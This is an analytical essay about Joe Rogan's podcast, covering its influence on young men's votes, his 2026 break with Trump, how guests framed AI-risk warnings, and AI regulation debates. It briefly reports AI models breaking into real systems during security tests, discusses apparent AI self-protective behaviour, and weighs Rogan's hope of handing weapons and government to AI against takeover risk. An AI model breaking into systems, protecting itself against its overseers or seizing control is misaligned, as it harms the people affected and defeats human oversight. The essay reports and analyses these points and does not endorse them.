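The effect also looks surprisingly large. If the share of young men playing Rogan on a given day rises by half a percentage point, then roughly 3.5% of young men are new listeners if each tunes in once a week, or 15% if each tunes in once a month. To move the whole group by 2.5 points, the show would have had to change the votes of about seven in ten of the new weekly listeners, or one in six of the monthly ones. Only the second is imaginable. The panel leaves out clips on other platforms, so Rogan may have reached more people. Still, the extra listening faded after about five months, while the researchers counted votes up to two years after an event.

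The voting records don't show who listened to Rogan, so living near a UFC event serves as a proxy for listening. The records also cover only people who voted in a Democratic or Republican primary, and eight states are missing. Primary voters tend to be unusually interested in politics, so the data leave out many of the disengaged young men whom Trump's campaign was trying to reach. The measure is the Republican share of primary voters, which can rise without anyone switching parties if more Republicans turn out or more Democrats stay home.

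Even so, this is the best available evidence that the show persuades people, because the timing of a fight has little to do with the politics of the young men who live nearby. But it comes from people whom a local event drew to Rogan, and regular listeners may react differently.

### The survey of listeners' votes

The survey in *From Punchlines to Politics* asked people whether they listened and how they voted. Only about 160 of its 1,600 respondents were listeners. According to Petrova, listening was the second-strongest predictor of a Trump vote in 2024, after a Trump vote in 2020, and a stronger one than party identification. The researchers also controlled for age, income, education, interest in government and use of other media, including Fox News.

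Outpredicting party identification is less impressive than it sounds. Most 2020 Trump voters were Republicans, so when a model includes both past vote and party, past vote can account for much of what party would otherwise explain. Past vote is also a poor control for the youngest adults. Anyone under 22 at the 2024 election was too young to vote in 2020, so the model couldn't use an earlier vote to distinguish longtime Trump supporters from recent converts in that group.

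Persuasion and sorting would both produce this result. The researchers asked about listening in early 2025, a few months after the Trump interview, so some respondents may have started listening because Trump had been on the show. The researchers acknowledge that the survey can't show what caused the votes.

Raw Story's *'Cracks in Trump's coalition' appear as key influencers threaten GOP's 2028 odds* quotes an NBC News report on focus groups of Trump voters aged 18 to 29, in which a handful said that people like Rogan and the podcaster Theo Von had helped persuade them. This is a small number of voters, and people don't always know why they voted as they did. But it would be odd if the show had persuaded nobody, and the UFC results also suggest some persuasion. Probably both persuasion and sorting occurred, with sorting accounting for some unknown part of the strong link in the survey.

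### Rogan's break with Trump

The alliance didn't last long. By the autumn of 2025, several of the podcasters who had hosted Trump were distancing themselves from his immigration crackdown, as The Daily Beast reported, and NBC News was asking whether their disagreements with the administration would cost him support. Cartwright (2026), in *Every Time Joe Rogan Broke With Donald Trump in 2026*, lists what Rogan said the following year:

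- In January he compared some tactics of ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency, to those of the Gestapo.
- In March he said the war in Iran made no sense given what Trump had promised, and called many of Trump's supporters "dorks".
- In June he warned that masked officers on the streets set a precedent that "a different ruler" could abuse.
- In October he objected to the detention of American citizens in immigration operations.

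That October he also said that some of what Trump stood for had "turned out to not be real", such as the promise of no wars, according to Buchanan (2026), in *Young Men Are Abandoning the ‘Pod Bros’ Who Got Trump Elected*. He was still criticizing Trump in late November, when he said, "This is not what we signed up for," as Boykin-Patterson (2026) reported in *Joe Rogan Launches Furious F-Bomb Attack on Loser Trump*.

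None of this made Rogan a Democrat, and Buchanan notes that Rogan rejects the idea that the Democrats were any better. In September he described himself as "left-wing my whole life" apart from helping Trump, which is hard to reconcile with the right-populist transcripts but fits the New York University scores quite well. His complaints about masked police and broken promises are still complaints about people in power, but Trump's administration had become one of the targets.

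Young men turned against Trump during the same period. Drucker (2026) reported on March 2 that polling for Third Way, a centrist Democratic think tank, found that only 32% of men aged 18 to 29 approved of his performance. Most of the criticisms in Cartwright's list came later. Rogan may have been following his audience, or both may have been reacting to the same news. He seems to see it that way too. After the Republicans' heavy losses in the November midterm elections, he said that they "didn't just lose the podcast bros, they lost most of the country" (Cartwright, 2026, *Joe Rogan Issues Warning to Trump After Midterm Losses*).

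In those elections, men under 30 voted for Democratic House candidates by 66% to 31%, according to Mesa. The Democrats' lead among them grew by 32 points, from 3 in 2024 to 35. Among women under 30, who make up a small part of Rogan's audience, it grew by 33 points, and they remained much more Democratic than young men. If Rogan had led his listeners away from Trump, young men should have swung further than young women. The war and the economy are more likely explanations for the shift than Rogan's podcast.

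It isn't clear how many young men changed their minds, either. Of midterm voters who said they had backed Trump in 2024, 91% voted for a Republican House candidate and only 7% for a Democrat. These figures cover every age group, and young Trump voters may have defected more often, but some of the swing probably came from Trump voters who stayed home. Mesa also warns that the two surveys used different methods and that fewer people usually vote in midterms, so the size of the swing is only an estimate.

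The result weakens the case that 2024 was a realignment. Deckman (2026), in *The Gen Z Midterm Vote and What It Means*, points out that voters under 30 chose Democrats by 73% to 25%, almost the same as the 72% to 23% in the 2018 midterms. Trump was president both times, so young people may lean heavily Democratic when he is in office and less so when he isn't. Better figures should come in spring 2027, when Pew Research Center publishes its study of people whose votes it has checked against official records.

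Rogan's favorability among young men also fell, from 53% at the start of Trump's second term to 42% in October 2026, according to polling by the news outlet Puck that Cartwright cites. Some of the men he lost may be Trump supporters who resent his criticism of Trump, and others may be former Trump supporters who blame Rogan for the endorsement. The poll covered young men in general, so it doesn't show what his listeners think.

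Information about the listeners themselves is missing. Neither Mesa nor CIRCLE reports the vote by podcast habits. The midterm poll that Mesa used had about 79,500 respondents. If a tenth of them listened to Rogan, a single question about podcasts would have identified nearly 8,000 listeners, far more than any survey of his audience. Repeating the UFC comparison for 2026 wouldn't help much, because it showed effects only in presidential primaries with Sanders or Trump on the ballot, and there were none that year.

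## AI warnings framed as distrust of companies and government

Rogan's listeners have heard AI warnings from activists, security advisers, a computer scientist and Rogan himself. Most of these warnings blame the companies that build AI. They differ more on remedies, which guests often propose and Rogan usually doesn't. In September 2026 he even floated giving AI more power, on the grounds that human governments have done so badly.

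The table sorts six sets of remarks by target, remedy and the speaker's standing (the reason listeners have to take the speaker seriously). Most of the wording comes from press reports and episode summaries, not full transcripts, so a speaker marked "None reported" may have suggested a remedy elsewhere in a long conversation.

| Remarks | Who or what is to blame | Remedy | Speaker's standing |
|---|---|---|---|
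| Aza Raskin and Tristan Harris, December 2023 | Incentives that make AI companies race | Slower development, liability for harm, international coordination | Technologists who turned against social media |
| Jeremie and Edouard Harris, 2024 | Competition that leaves safety and security behind | Licenses and limits on computing power (in their written plan) | National security insiders |
| Roman Yampolskiy, July 2025 | The larger AI labs | None reported | Computer scientist who wrote a book on the subject |
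| Rogan on Sam Altman, July 2025 | Altman himself | None reported, except that people must confront the danger | Host who had interviewed Altman |
| Rogan to Carlo Rovelli, September 2026 | Human governments, for their wars | Hand some of government to AI | Host talking to a physicist |
| Rogan to Sam Morril, September 2026 | No one in particular | None reported | Host talking to a comedian |

A table like this records what was said on the show but doesn't measure how listeners interpreted it. Someone who hears Rogan attack the head of an AI company may become more worried about AI, or may conclude only that the executive is untrustworthy.

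Rogan's quoted remarks about AI aren't a random sample of what he says about it. Journalists quote him when he says something startling, but don't report calm discussions of chatbots in episodes about other subjects. To learn how often people on the show blame companies, researchers would have to classify every passage about AI, with at least two people working independently so that they could check how often they agree.

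### Incentives and villains

Raskin and Harris founded the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigned against the harms of social media before it took up AI. According to Deciphr AI's *Joe Rogan Experience #2076*, a machine-made summary with extracts, they described to Rogan a race for market dominance among OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Facebook and Microsoft. Each company gains by releasing a more capable system, and a company that stops to run more safety tests risks losing customers to one that doesn't.

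They had made the same argument about social media, which they called "first contact between humanity and AI". The platforms tuned their software to hold people's attention, and personalized outrage turned out to hold it very well. A platform can therefore make its users angrier even if nobody at the company wants that.

If incentives are the problem, firing a chief executive won't help much, because the next one will face the same pressure. The warning is less populist than it may sound, because it doesn't depend on a corrupt elite, as a populist story does. Fairly decent people can end up doing something terrible under this pressure. The warning is also a natural argument for rules that bind every company at once, since a company that slows down alone falls behind. One of the guests said, "If you do not coordinate that race will end in tragedy."

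Rogan has criticized Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, personally. Altman appeared on the show in late 2023. Nearly two years later, Rogan told Yampolskiy that the interview had felt like talking to a politician in the middle of a presidential campaign, according to TheWrap's *Joe Rogan Says OpenAI’s Sam Altman Comes Across Like He’s Running for President*. He said that a focus group seemed to have vetted everything Altman said, and dismissed the answers as "all bulls–t". He described Altman as leaving the studio and going on building a "monster that is going to destroy the human race" without admitting it.

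The comparison with a politician extends many listeners' existing suspicion of Washington to Silicon Valley. It doesn't depend on technical knowledge or party loyalty.

Altman's careful manner is weak evidence about AI. The head of a large company has lawyers, investors and rivals to think about, so he would probably choose his words carefully whether OpenAI's systems were dangerous or safe. His manner is better evidence about how far to trust his reassurances. But even if those reassurances are worthless, listeners still need some other reason to believe that AI is dangerous.

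Blaming one man also makes it easy to excuse the others. In the same conversation, Rogan said he had nothing against Altman, who seemed a "very nice guy". He also mentioned that Musk, who owns a rival AI company, dislikes Altman. A listener who takes Musk's side could conclude that AI is safe in the right hands, which is nearly the opposite of what Raskin and Harris argued.

Yampolskiy's own complaint in that episode was about consent. He said the larger labs are "running this experiment on 8 billion people" who haven't agreed to it and couldn't, because nobody understands what they would be agreeing to. A vote or a public consultation might fix a failure to ask, but if nobody can give informed consent, his argument points toward not running the experiment at all.

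Consent is a cue that doesn't clearly belong to either party. It is a standard demand in medical ethics, and opponents of COVID vaccine mandates also relied on it, so listeners who remember Rogan's episodes about the pandemic may find it familiar. Shortform's *#2518* (2026) summarizes Rogan's June 2026 conversation with the comedian Tim Dillon as exploring how economic and political elites make policy without real public consent, and lists AI among the new means of surveillance and control. This summary places companies and government on the same side, against the public.

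Tristan Harris may also have moved toward blaming particular people. In November 2025 he was a guest on another podcast, *The Diary of a CEO*. The Singju Post (2025) introduced its transcript of the interview by blaming the race on a "tiny group of CEOs" who privately accept a serious risk of extinction while promising the public abundance. That is much closer to "a few companies are gambling with your life" than to the talk of incentives in 2023. But the phrase comes from the site's introduction, and people who write introductions tend to want someone to blame, so it doesn't establish that Harris himself had changed his emphasis.

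### Insiders and people who left

Brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who are not related to Tristan, run Gladstone AI, a company that advises the US government on AI risks. In 2024, the year they came on the show, they published *Defense in Depth*, an action plan that the State Department commissioned. It warns that AI could help people build weapons and that developers could lose control of their systems. It also says that AI labs have strong reasons to expand their systems quickly and much weaker reasons to spend money on safety and security.

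The plan's diagnosis is close to Raskin and Harris's, but its remedies clearly fit the "experts say government must license AI" framing. It proposes a new federal agency, limits on the computing power companies can use to train a model, and a requirement to get permission before building the most advanced systems.

The brothers' connection with the State Department could help or hurt them with this audience. A listener who respects the security services may assume that the brothers have seen something serious, while one who thinks officials exaggerate threats to gain power may dismiss them out of habit. In 2024 the department was also part of the Biden administration, so a Republican listener could have discounted the plan for that reason alone.

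Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin can present themselves as people who know how the industry works and no longer depend on it. Harris is a former design ethicist at Google, according to Civilization Emerging's description of an earlier Rogan episode, *Tristan Harris & Daniel Schmachtenberger*. Raskin designed infinite scroll, the feature that keeps loading new posts as you move down a page, and has since become a critic of it. In The Great Simplification's *TGS 214 Tristan Harris Transcript* (2026), Harris recalled that calls in January 2023 from people inside the AI labs led both men to take up AI.

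The most recent example is Jacob Coxon. West (2026), in *Joe Rogan Issues Terrifying Warning About Future of AI*, reported that Coxon had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI and quit Anthropic because he thought the companies were "gambling with our lives". Coxon also said that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. West says this warning came before Rogan's remarks to Morril, but doesn't quote Rogan mentioning Coxon.

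A distrustful audience may find an insider who quit the most credible expert, because he has inside knowledge and gave something up to speak. An official or professor with the same knowledge still belongs to an institution that the listener may dislike. If so, "expert" is too broad a category for predicting how Rogan's listeners will react, and an experiment should compare an engineer who quit with one who now works for a federal agency.

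Leaving a company doesn't make someone neutral. The Center for Humane Technology is an advocacy group, and it needs people to care about the dangers it describes. Gladstone AI would probably get more work if the government took its advice. A skeptical listener could question the motives of both, as Rogan questioned Altman's.

### Remedies for people who trust nobody

Raskin and Harris made distrust central to their argument. One of them asked, "Who would you trust with that power?" and went through the candidates, from corporations and chief executives to institutions and government. They concluded that people would have to either "slow down somehow" or "invent a new kind of government that we can trust", whereas in many conversations about politics, a question like that leads to the conclusion that everyone should be left alone.

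This is a real example of a warning that mixes the usual cues. It portrays companies as reckless, as an anti-elite message would, and demands public action, as a regulatory one would. Listeners can accept it without thinking well of the present government, but they have to believe that a better one is possible. Someone who thinks all governments go bad would have to choose slowing down, and it is hard to see who other than governments could make every company do that.

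The guests' proposal that companies face "costs and liability" when they cause harm partly avoids this problem. If a company has to pay for the damage its system does, cutting corners on safety becomes expensive for it and its rivals, and no official has to decide in advance which systems are safe. Liability still depends on courts and lawmakers, but a listener who dislikes federal agencies may object to it less than to a licensing office.

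They also wanted a public movement like the one against nuclear weapons to put pressure on governments and companies, which would require listeners to act themselves. Published accounts of Rogan's own warnings show him very alarmed but rarely telling listeners what to do. He agreed with Yampolskiy that the danger "must be confronted", but didn't say who should confront it.

In 2025 Rogan was appalled by a proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, according to the forum post *joe rogan on ai safety*, so it would be wrong to conclude that he is against rules. He may not think that coming up with policy is his job.

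These episodes are hard to use as a test of whether the audience prefers warnings without a remedy. On the show, those warnings tend to come from Rogan, whom regular listeners feel they know, while warnings with a remedy tend to come from guests they may never have heard of. If the audience liked Rogan's warnings better, the reason could be the missing remedy or Rogan himself. An episode in which Rogan argued for AI licenses, or one in which an unfamiliar guest attacked the companies but proposed no remedy, would best separate the two explanations.

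Government is rarely the main culprit in the warnings, even though Rogan often criticizes it. In the remarks to Dillon, it shares the blame with business. The investor Marc Andreessen, who came on the show to complain about the Biden administration's plans for AI, did mainly blame government, but he was attacking regulation, not warning about the technology.

### Who controls the "digital god"

In July 2026 Rogan complained that a few people could control a "digital god", which is a warning about power. He had used the phrase before, when he was worried about how fast AI was improving. Calfkicker's *Joe Rogan on AI* quotes that earlier conversation with Bob Lazar, who is known for saying that he worked on alien spacecraft for the US government. Rogan said that "we're making a digital god", and Lazar agreed. Rogan also mentioned that some engineers already believe that models such as Anthropic's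 Claude are sentient.

In the July complaint, a few people have power over everyone else, but the "we" in the conversation with Lazar means that humanity is doing this to itself. Rogan went further in a talk with the anthropologist Michael P. Masters. Calfkicker's *Joe Rogan: I Think That’s Our Task* reports that Rogan called creating an "artificial God" our task as a species and said that the desire for newer phones, faster cars and bigger houses drives us toward it. On that view, everyone who upgrades a phone is helping, so there is no particular group to blame.

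The two versions also describe different dangers. If a few people can control the digital god, engineers have worked out how to make it obey, and the remaining question is who gives the orders. In that case, spreading the technology more widely, for example by making companies publish their models, might help. If nobody can control it, giving everyone a copy would make things worse. A person can consistently worry about both, because a company might keep control of its systems for years and then lose control of a later one. But a listener who has taken in only the July complaint has a reason to want AI in more hands, and some people who warn about loss of control think that would be a disaster.

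Rogan mixed the two dangers again in late September 2026, while talking to Morril. West reports that he compared the state of AI to George Orwell's *1984* "on steroids", then added *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*. In Orwell's novel the rulers control the technology and use it to watch everybody, whereas in the two films the machines have turned on people.

He then said that AI systems were already breaking into websites and that people were treating it as no big deal, "but what about when they take over the power grid?" The claim about break-ins was true. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published that month, describes four cases in which its models broke into real systems during security tests because of a mistake in the setup. Taking over the power grid would be a big step from there, but unlike the comparison with *The Terminator*, this warning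 starts from something that had happened.

The question about the grid is also unusual because it has almost no political cues. It contains no reference to a company, party or agency, and no call for a law, and everybody uses electricity, whatever their politics. If listeners are receptive to AI warnings because they distrust elites, they should respond less to this warning than to the attack on Altman. If they respond just as well, they may only need a danger they can picture.

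By then, anyone taking political cues on AI would have had to choose between Trump's and Rogan's. Scribner (2026) noted that month in *Joe Rogan's "crazy" idea for ending all wars* that Trump wanted to speed up AI development to compete with China. Listeners loyal to the president had a reason to dismiss Rogan's fears, while those who had followed Rogan in turning against the administration had a reason to share them.

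### When distrust of government favors AI

About two weeks before he brought up *The Terminator*, Rogan told Rovelli about his "crazy hope" that people would eventually "farm off" government tasks to AI, including "how we interact with other countries", according to Scribner. He asked Rovelli to imagine that every international military conflict ended at once because AI governed the use of weapons. He knew the idea would terrify people, but told them to think of the disasters humans had caused by doing the job themselves. He also conceded that "AI taking over our world is f***ing horrifying".

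A person can hold both opinions. People choose to hand a task to AI and might be able to reverse that choice, while a takeover happens without their consent. The distinction is less clear when the task is controlling the weapons, because people would have little to bargain with if the AI refused to give them back. *The Terminator* begins more or less this way, with an American defense system that the military has put in charge of its nuclear arsenal.

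Rogan argues for the idea almost entirely from the failures of people. Governments have fought terrible wars, so he thinks something else should be tried. Even if you share his opinion of governments, it doesn't follow that AI would do better. It would have to pursue peace, judge what other countries were likely to do, and resist attempts to misuse it, and the record of human leaders is no evidence of whether it could.

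Somebody would also have to build such an AI, probably one of the companies that Rogan and his guests had spent three years criticizing, perhaps Altman's. Rogan's complaint in July, that a few people could control a digital god, is a very good objection to his hope in September. If AI ran foreign policy, control might pass from politicians to the people who write the AI's instructions.

The episode complicates the idea that distrust of government makes Rogan's listeners receptive to AI warnings. People who distrust officials have reason to fear AI if they expect officials to use it to spy on people, but they have reason to welcome it if they expect it to replace those officials. Within a single month, Rogan made a comparison with *1984*, which fits the fear of surveillance, and expressed hope for an end to war, which fits the idea of AI replacing officials.

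The first picture is closer to what is happening now, since the people Rogan would like AI to replace are using it. Scribner points out that the US government already uses AI in military operations and policymaking, while keeping humans in the chain of command accountable.

Rogan has expressed this kind of hope more than once. In December 2025 a columnist in The Irish Times (2025) described a clip in which he suggested that Jesus might return as an AI. "What is more virgin than a computer?" he asked, and went on to imagine a brilliant, loving and powerful being that would give people advice and show them how to live. Both remarks treat AI as an authority without the usual human faults, an idea likely to appeal most to people who have lost faith in existing authorities.

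Some of the sharpest criticism of the Rovelli remarks came from the right. Amy Kremer, a veteran Tea Party and pro-Trump activist, chairs Humans First, a group that wants people to keep more control over AI. She told Fox News Digital that "AI is a tool, not a governing authority." She said AI has no soul or conscience and "no accountability to the American people", and that decisions about war must stay in human hands.

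Rogan's hope and Kremer's answer are equally populist. Rogan would take power from leaders who keep starting wars, and Kremer would keep it from machines that voters can't remove. Neither defends experts or federal agencies. A study that recorded only whether a remark was anti-elite would group the two together, even though they disagree completely about what AI should be allowed to do.

Giving the episode a single score, as the New York University researchers did for politics, would hide the conflict because the hopeful and frightened remarks would cancel out. A fan who heard the whole episode might remember only the remarks he already agreed with.

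Listeners had heard a middle position three years earlier, when Raskin and Harris suggested using AI to look for new ways of settling conflicts, much as game-playing programs discover moves no human has tried. They cited Taiwan, where the digital minister, Audrey Tang, was using AI to draft statements that people on opposing sides could accept. People would still decide whether to adopt what the AI proposed. This approach addresses Rogan's complaint that human leaders are bad at making peace, and it would probably satisfy Kremer, because voters could still remove whoever signed the treaty.

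A survey of Rogan's listeners could show which of these views they hold by asking who they expect to control powerful AI: the government, the companies, ordinary users or nobody. A survey that measured only distrust of the government would not show whether listeners would rather keep AI out of power or put AI in charge.

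## How the host and his guests presented AI regulation

Marc Andreessen gave Rogan's listeners a detailed case against AI regulation in November 2024, soon after Trump won the election. Andreessen helped create Mosaic, the first widely used web browser, and co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in young technology companies. He and Rogan were delighted with the election result. In the machine-made transcript in Speak AI's *#2234*, their main discussion of AI regulation starts almost two and a half hours in, after long passages that blamed Biden's officials for online censorship and for banks closing people's accounts.

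### Andreessen's argument

The argument has five steps, which Andreessen spread over several parts of the conversation:

1. Biden officials had pressured social media companies to remove posts. Andreessen said that some of the pressure came straight from the White House, and some from universities and nonprofits that the government paid to do what it couldn't legally do itself.
2. The same officials wanted to control AI. That is easier when only a few companies make it, so they planned to favor a small cartel that they could put "in a headlock", and to keep start-ups out.
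3. Some of the big AI companies wanted this too. A big company's worst fear is a new rival with better technology. Thousands of pages of rules would stop the rival, because a big company can pay 10,000 lawyers and compliance staff and a start-up can't.
4. In return for this protection, the companies would do whatever the government asked, including making their AI systems follow its politics.
5. The result would be far worse than censorship on social media, because "AI is gonna be the control layer on everything". It would affect what children learn, who gets a loan and whether your front door opens.

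Andreessen called the bargain between officials and big companies regulatory capture. His main example was the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened bank regulation after the 2008 financial crisis. He said that politicians presented it as a cure for banks that were too big to fail, but that those banks grew bigger and the number of new banks fell to zero. Zero is an exaggeration, since regulators have approved some new banks since then. But new banks did become rare, plausibly in part because of the cost of following the rules, though very low interest rates after the crisis also made starting a bank less attractive.

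A listener could accept the point about banks without believing anything about censorship, because well-meaning officials can write rules that only big companies can afford to follow. The censorship argument assumes that officials want to control what people say. By combining the two arguments, Andreessen turned a point about compliance costs into a populist story in which powerful companies and officials work together against everyone else.

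He cited meetings in the spring of 2024 as evidence of the government's plans, and called them the most alarming he had ever attended. He said officials told him that there would be two or three AI companies, that the government would control them completely, and that there was no point in funding start-ups. This is one participant's account, and he didn't name the officials or the agency on the show.

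Nothing in Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI amounts to the plan Andreessen described. The order required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. It also told agencies to promote competition in AI, and it set no limit on the number of companies. This doesn't prove Andreessen wrong, because officials may say things in a meeting that they would never put in an order.

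Andreessen also had money at stake. He told Rogan that the big AI companies feared his firm would fund a start-up that would "eat their lunch". His firm would lose business if strict rules kept start-ups out. Rogan was suspicious of Altman's reassurances about AI, and listeners had at least as much reason to be suspicious of Andreessen's warnings about regulation.

Rogan accepted Andreessen's account of the government's plans. He said he hadn't known that the government was cracking down on AI as it had on social media, and he said of the plans, "That should terrify everybody". He objected to giving bureaucrats control of perhaps the biggest change in human history when they "can't even balance the budget". But he was happy to rely on Andreessen, a successful investor, as an expert, and told him that it helped to hear such things from someone who "actually knows what they're talking about".

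When Rogan asked what anyone does after a meeting like that, the exchange ended with the line "You go endorse Donald Trump." A listener who took this at face value would now associate opposing AI regulation with supporting Trump.

### Government pressure on Facebook

Two months later, Mark Zuckerberg told Rogan about government pressure on Meta, the company he runs, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In the transcript in Speak AI's *#2255*, he says that people in the Biden administration pushed Meta to take down true statements about COVID vaccines, including posts that said the vaccines might have side effects. He said they would phone his staff and "scream at them and curse".

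Zuckerberg said that Meta refused to remove things that were true. It also refused to remove a joke that showed Leonardo DiCaprio looking at a television, with a caption saying that people who took the vaccine would be owed money in ten years. Biden then said publicly that the platforms were killing people, and, according to Zuckerberg, several government agencies began investigating Meta.

This account is more persuasive because Zuckerberg wasn't hostile to the vaccination campaign. He said vaccines do more good than harm, and that early in the pandemic he had thought it reasonable to defer somewhat to the health authorities. But he said he hadn't taken part in the conversations with officials. He doubted that anyone had recorded the calls, though he told Rogan that a House investigation had published some of the emails.

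Andreessen sat on Meta's board, so his account and Zuckerberg's were less independent than they may have sounded. The law was also less clear than Andreessen suggested when he called the pressure "flatly illegal". In June 2024 the Supreme Court threw out a lawsuit over this kind of pressure because the people suing hadn't shown that the government was responsible for the harm they feared. The court didn't decide whether officials had broken the law.

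The episode gives good support to the first step of Andreessen's argument, that officials pressured companies about what people could post. It gives much less support to his claim that AI regulation would lead to the same pressure. The officials who shouted at Meta's staff didn't need a special law for social media, and they could pressure an AI company just as easily if Congress never passed a law about AI.

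A licensing law could still make pressure from officials harder to resist. Meta could refuse, even if it faced consequences later, but a company that needs an official's permission to release its next model would risk much more by refusing. Anyone who found Zuckerberg convincing therefore has good reason to worry about AI licenses, but less reason to worry about rules that don't require permission.

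### Andreessen's return in 2026

Andreessen returned to the show on May 19, 2026, more than a year into Trump's second term. Shortform's *#2501* (2026), a machine-made summary of the episode, reports that he again called AI a "control layer", this time for medicine, law, education and government. He said that the values built into AI models would therefore affect all of society. He also said that Chinese models conform to Marxism and the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping, while American models reflect their programmers' biases.

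In 2024 he had also complained that most AI systems were politically biased, but presented government pressure as the main danger. In the 2026 summary, the biases of American models come from programmers. If that is right, keeping the government out won't make AI neutral. Competition might help by letting people choose between models with different biases, but they would need to know what those biases were. A rule requiring companies to publish the instructions they give their models would help with that, and companies would still be free to choose their own values.

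Andreessen also disputed the danger itself. He said that AI systems have no drives or survival instincts, and that when one seems to be protecting itself, it is acting out a story from its training data. He added that some of those stories come from people who warn about AI. He may be right about where the behavior comes from, but a system that controls real equipment could do as much damage by acting out a story as by acting on a drive. Listeners who accept Andreessen's argument have no reason to want rules against loss of control, whoever writes them.

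He then said that the left was becoming more hostile to AI and that people on the far right were joining it, so that supporters of Bernie Sanders and Tucker Carlson were now on the same side. He called this the "horseshoe theory", the idea that the two political extremes bend toward each other. The label may have put off Rogan's listeners less than he hoped, because people with heterodox views may like a cause that brings Sanders and Carlson together.

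Andreessen did accept rules for one use of AI. He defended Flock, a network of AI cameras that identifies cars for the police, and said it had helped to catch teenage shooting suspects near Austin. But he and Rogan recognized that corrupt officials could use such a system for personal revenge, and Andreessen stressed that it needs legal safeguards, transparent controls and penalties for misuse. This fits the rest of his argument fairly well, because these rules restrict the government rather than the companies he invests in.

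### The ten-year moratorium

Between Andreessen's two appearances, Rogan talked about AI safety for about twelve minutes near the start of episode 2331, from June 2025. He opposed a proposal for Congress to prevent states from regulating AI for ten years, and was astonished and appalled that it might happen.

The proposal was part of the "One Big Beautiful Bill", Trump's main budget bill, which House Republicans had narrowly passed. The text, as quoted in the notes to another podcast, No Agenda's *Java Shack*, begins "no State or political subdivision thereof may enforce". With some exceptions, it would have stopped states from enforcing any law, existing or new, that restricted AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems.

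The proposed ban on state AI regulation would not have stopped Congress from regulating AI, although some press coverage suggested it would. The headline material of Platformer's *How some Republicans changed their minds about AI safety* describes a ban on "any AI regulation at all". Such coverage makes it harder to know what Rogan was objecting to. If he thought the ban applied to everyone, he was defending the idea of having rules. If he understood that only the states would lose their powers, he may have been objecting to Washington giving them orders, a common complaint among people who distrust the federal government.

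Politico's *The 'big, beautiful bill' to ban state AI laws* reported that the industry backed the proposed ban, while state attorneys general and people worried about AI safety fiercely opposed it. Even some people who usually oppose regulating technology thought it was too broad and lasted too long.

The podcaster Theo Von called the AI provision in the One Big Beautiful Bill "really sketchy" when he interviewed Vice President Vance in June 2025. Vance defended it only mildly. In the extract in Media Matters' *Theo Von calls AI provision in GOP's One Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), he says he could go either way because he didn't want "California's progressive regulations" to control AI. He also predicted, correctly, that the provision wouldn't survive.

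Supporters of the moratorium had a reasonable argument. *How The U.S. “One Big Beautiful Bill” Will Shape AI Regulation* (2025), a letter from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, warns that separate state laws will create a shifting patchwork that hampers innovation and brings smaller benefits. The economist Patrick McLaughlin later compared the problem to shipping on the Rhine in medieval Germany, where boats had to keep stopping to pay tolls.

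The argument for the ten-year moratorium on state AI rules is close to what Andreessen had told Rogan about regulatory capture. A company with a large legal department can follow fifty different laws, but a start-up may not be able to. Someone fully convinced by Andreessen might well have supported the moratorium, but Rogan, who had found Andreessen so alarming six months earlier, was appalled by it. He may not have seen the connection, or he may have thought having no state rules was worse than having too many. He also didn't link the proposal to the venture capitalists who had supported Trump, although he had interviewed one of the best known.

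The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025, to remove the provision. Mintz's *Senate Strikes 10-Year AI State Law Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025) reports that Republican Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Democrat Maria Cantwell of Washington proposed the amendment. Senators had discussed a compromise that would have cut the moratorium to five years and tied it to federal broadband money. There is no good reason to give Rogan much credit for the result, because the vote was so lopsided and the provision had so many other opponents.

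People continued to pursue the idea after the vote. Some Republicans were already considering a separate bill in case the Senate removed the provision, according to a report in The Hill cited in a correction to *AI in the “Big Beautiful Bill” and Safety Concerns*, a podcast episode from CSIS, a Washington think tank. McLaughlin made his comparison with the Rhine in October 2026, in the Hoover Institution's *The Regulatory State(s)*, which describes AI leaders "begging" Congress and the White House to step in and polls showing that the public wants more oversight.

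### Which rules would allow censorship

Regulatory capture is a real risk, and AI seems quite vulnerable to it. The technology is hard to understand, so officials depend on AI companies for advice, and a few of those companies are very rich. But Andreessen talked about regulation as if it were one thing. Rules differ in how much power they give officials over a model's output and in how hard they are on small companies. The table gives a rough comparison.

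| Kind of rule | Officials' power over what a model says | Burden on small companies |
|---|---|---|
| A license to build or release a model | High, since officials can refuse or delay it for political reasons | High |
| Limits on what a model may say | High, unless courts strike them down | Medium |
| A duty to publish safety tests | Low, unless the tests cover political opinions | Low to medium |
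| A duty to report serious incidents | Low, if "incident" means something like a death or a break-in | Low |

A rule that requires companies to report incidents, such as a model breaking into a hospital's computers, doesn't restrict what the model can say about vaccines or presidents. It also doesn't require the government to approve a model first, so officials have no approval to withhold. Biden's executive order relied mainly on this kind of reporting for the most powerful models, but it also asked agencies to address discrimination by AI systems, which a critic could see as a way to bring politics into AI regulation.

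Reporting rules can also go wrong. If a law counted "harmful misinformation" as an incident, companies would have to report their models' output, and officials would again be judging speech. The definition of an incident would therefore be one of the most important parts of the law. Lawmakers could protect start-ups by applying the rules only to companies whose spending on training a model exceeds a very high threshold, although they would have to update the threshold as costs changed.

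Part of Andreessen's own argument supports written rules. When he described how start-up founders had lost their bank accounts, his main complaint was that no law, court or appeal was involved. Officials phoned the banks, he said, and nobody could trace the decision afterward. Anyone can read a reporting law, and a company can challenge it in court. If informal pressure is the problem, a narrow law that specifies what officials may demand is better than leaving them to make phone calls.

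Those who favor regulation also argue against waiting. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" in the *New York Times*, according to Jawbreaker's *The Race Against the AI Clock*. He thought AI might change the world fundamentally within two years, and that after ten years "all bets are off". He worried that states would be unable to act while the federal government still had no clear plan.

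A listener who remembered Andreessen's episode might take this as proof that he was right, since he had said that some leaders of big AI companies wanted regulation, and Amodei runs one of those companies. But the industry also backed the moratorium. Companies can benefit from having no rules as well as from rules that keep out rivals. A company's support for a law is a reason to read the law carefully, but it doesn't show whether the law is good.

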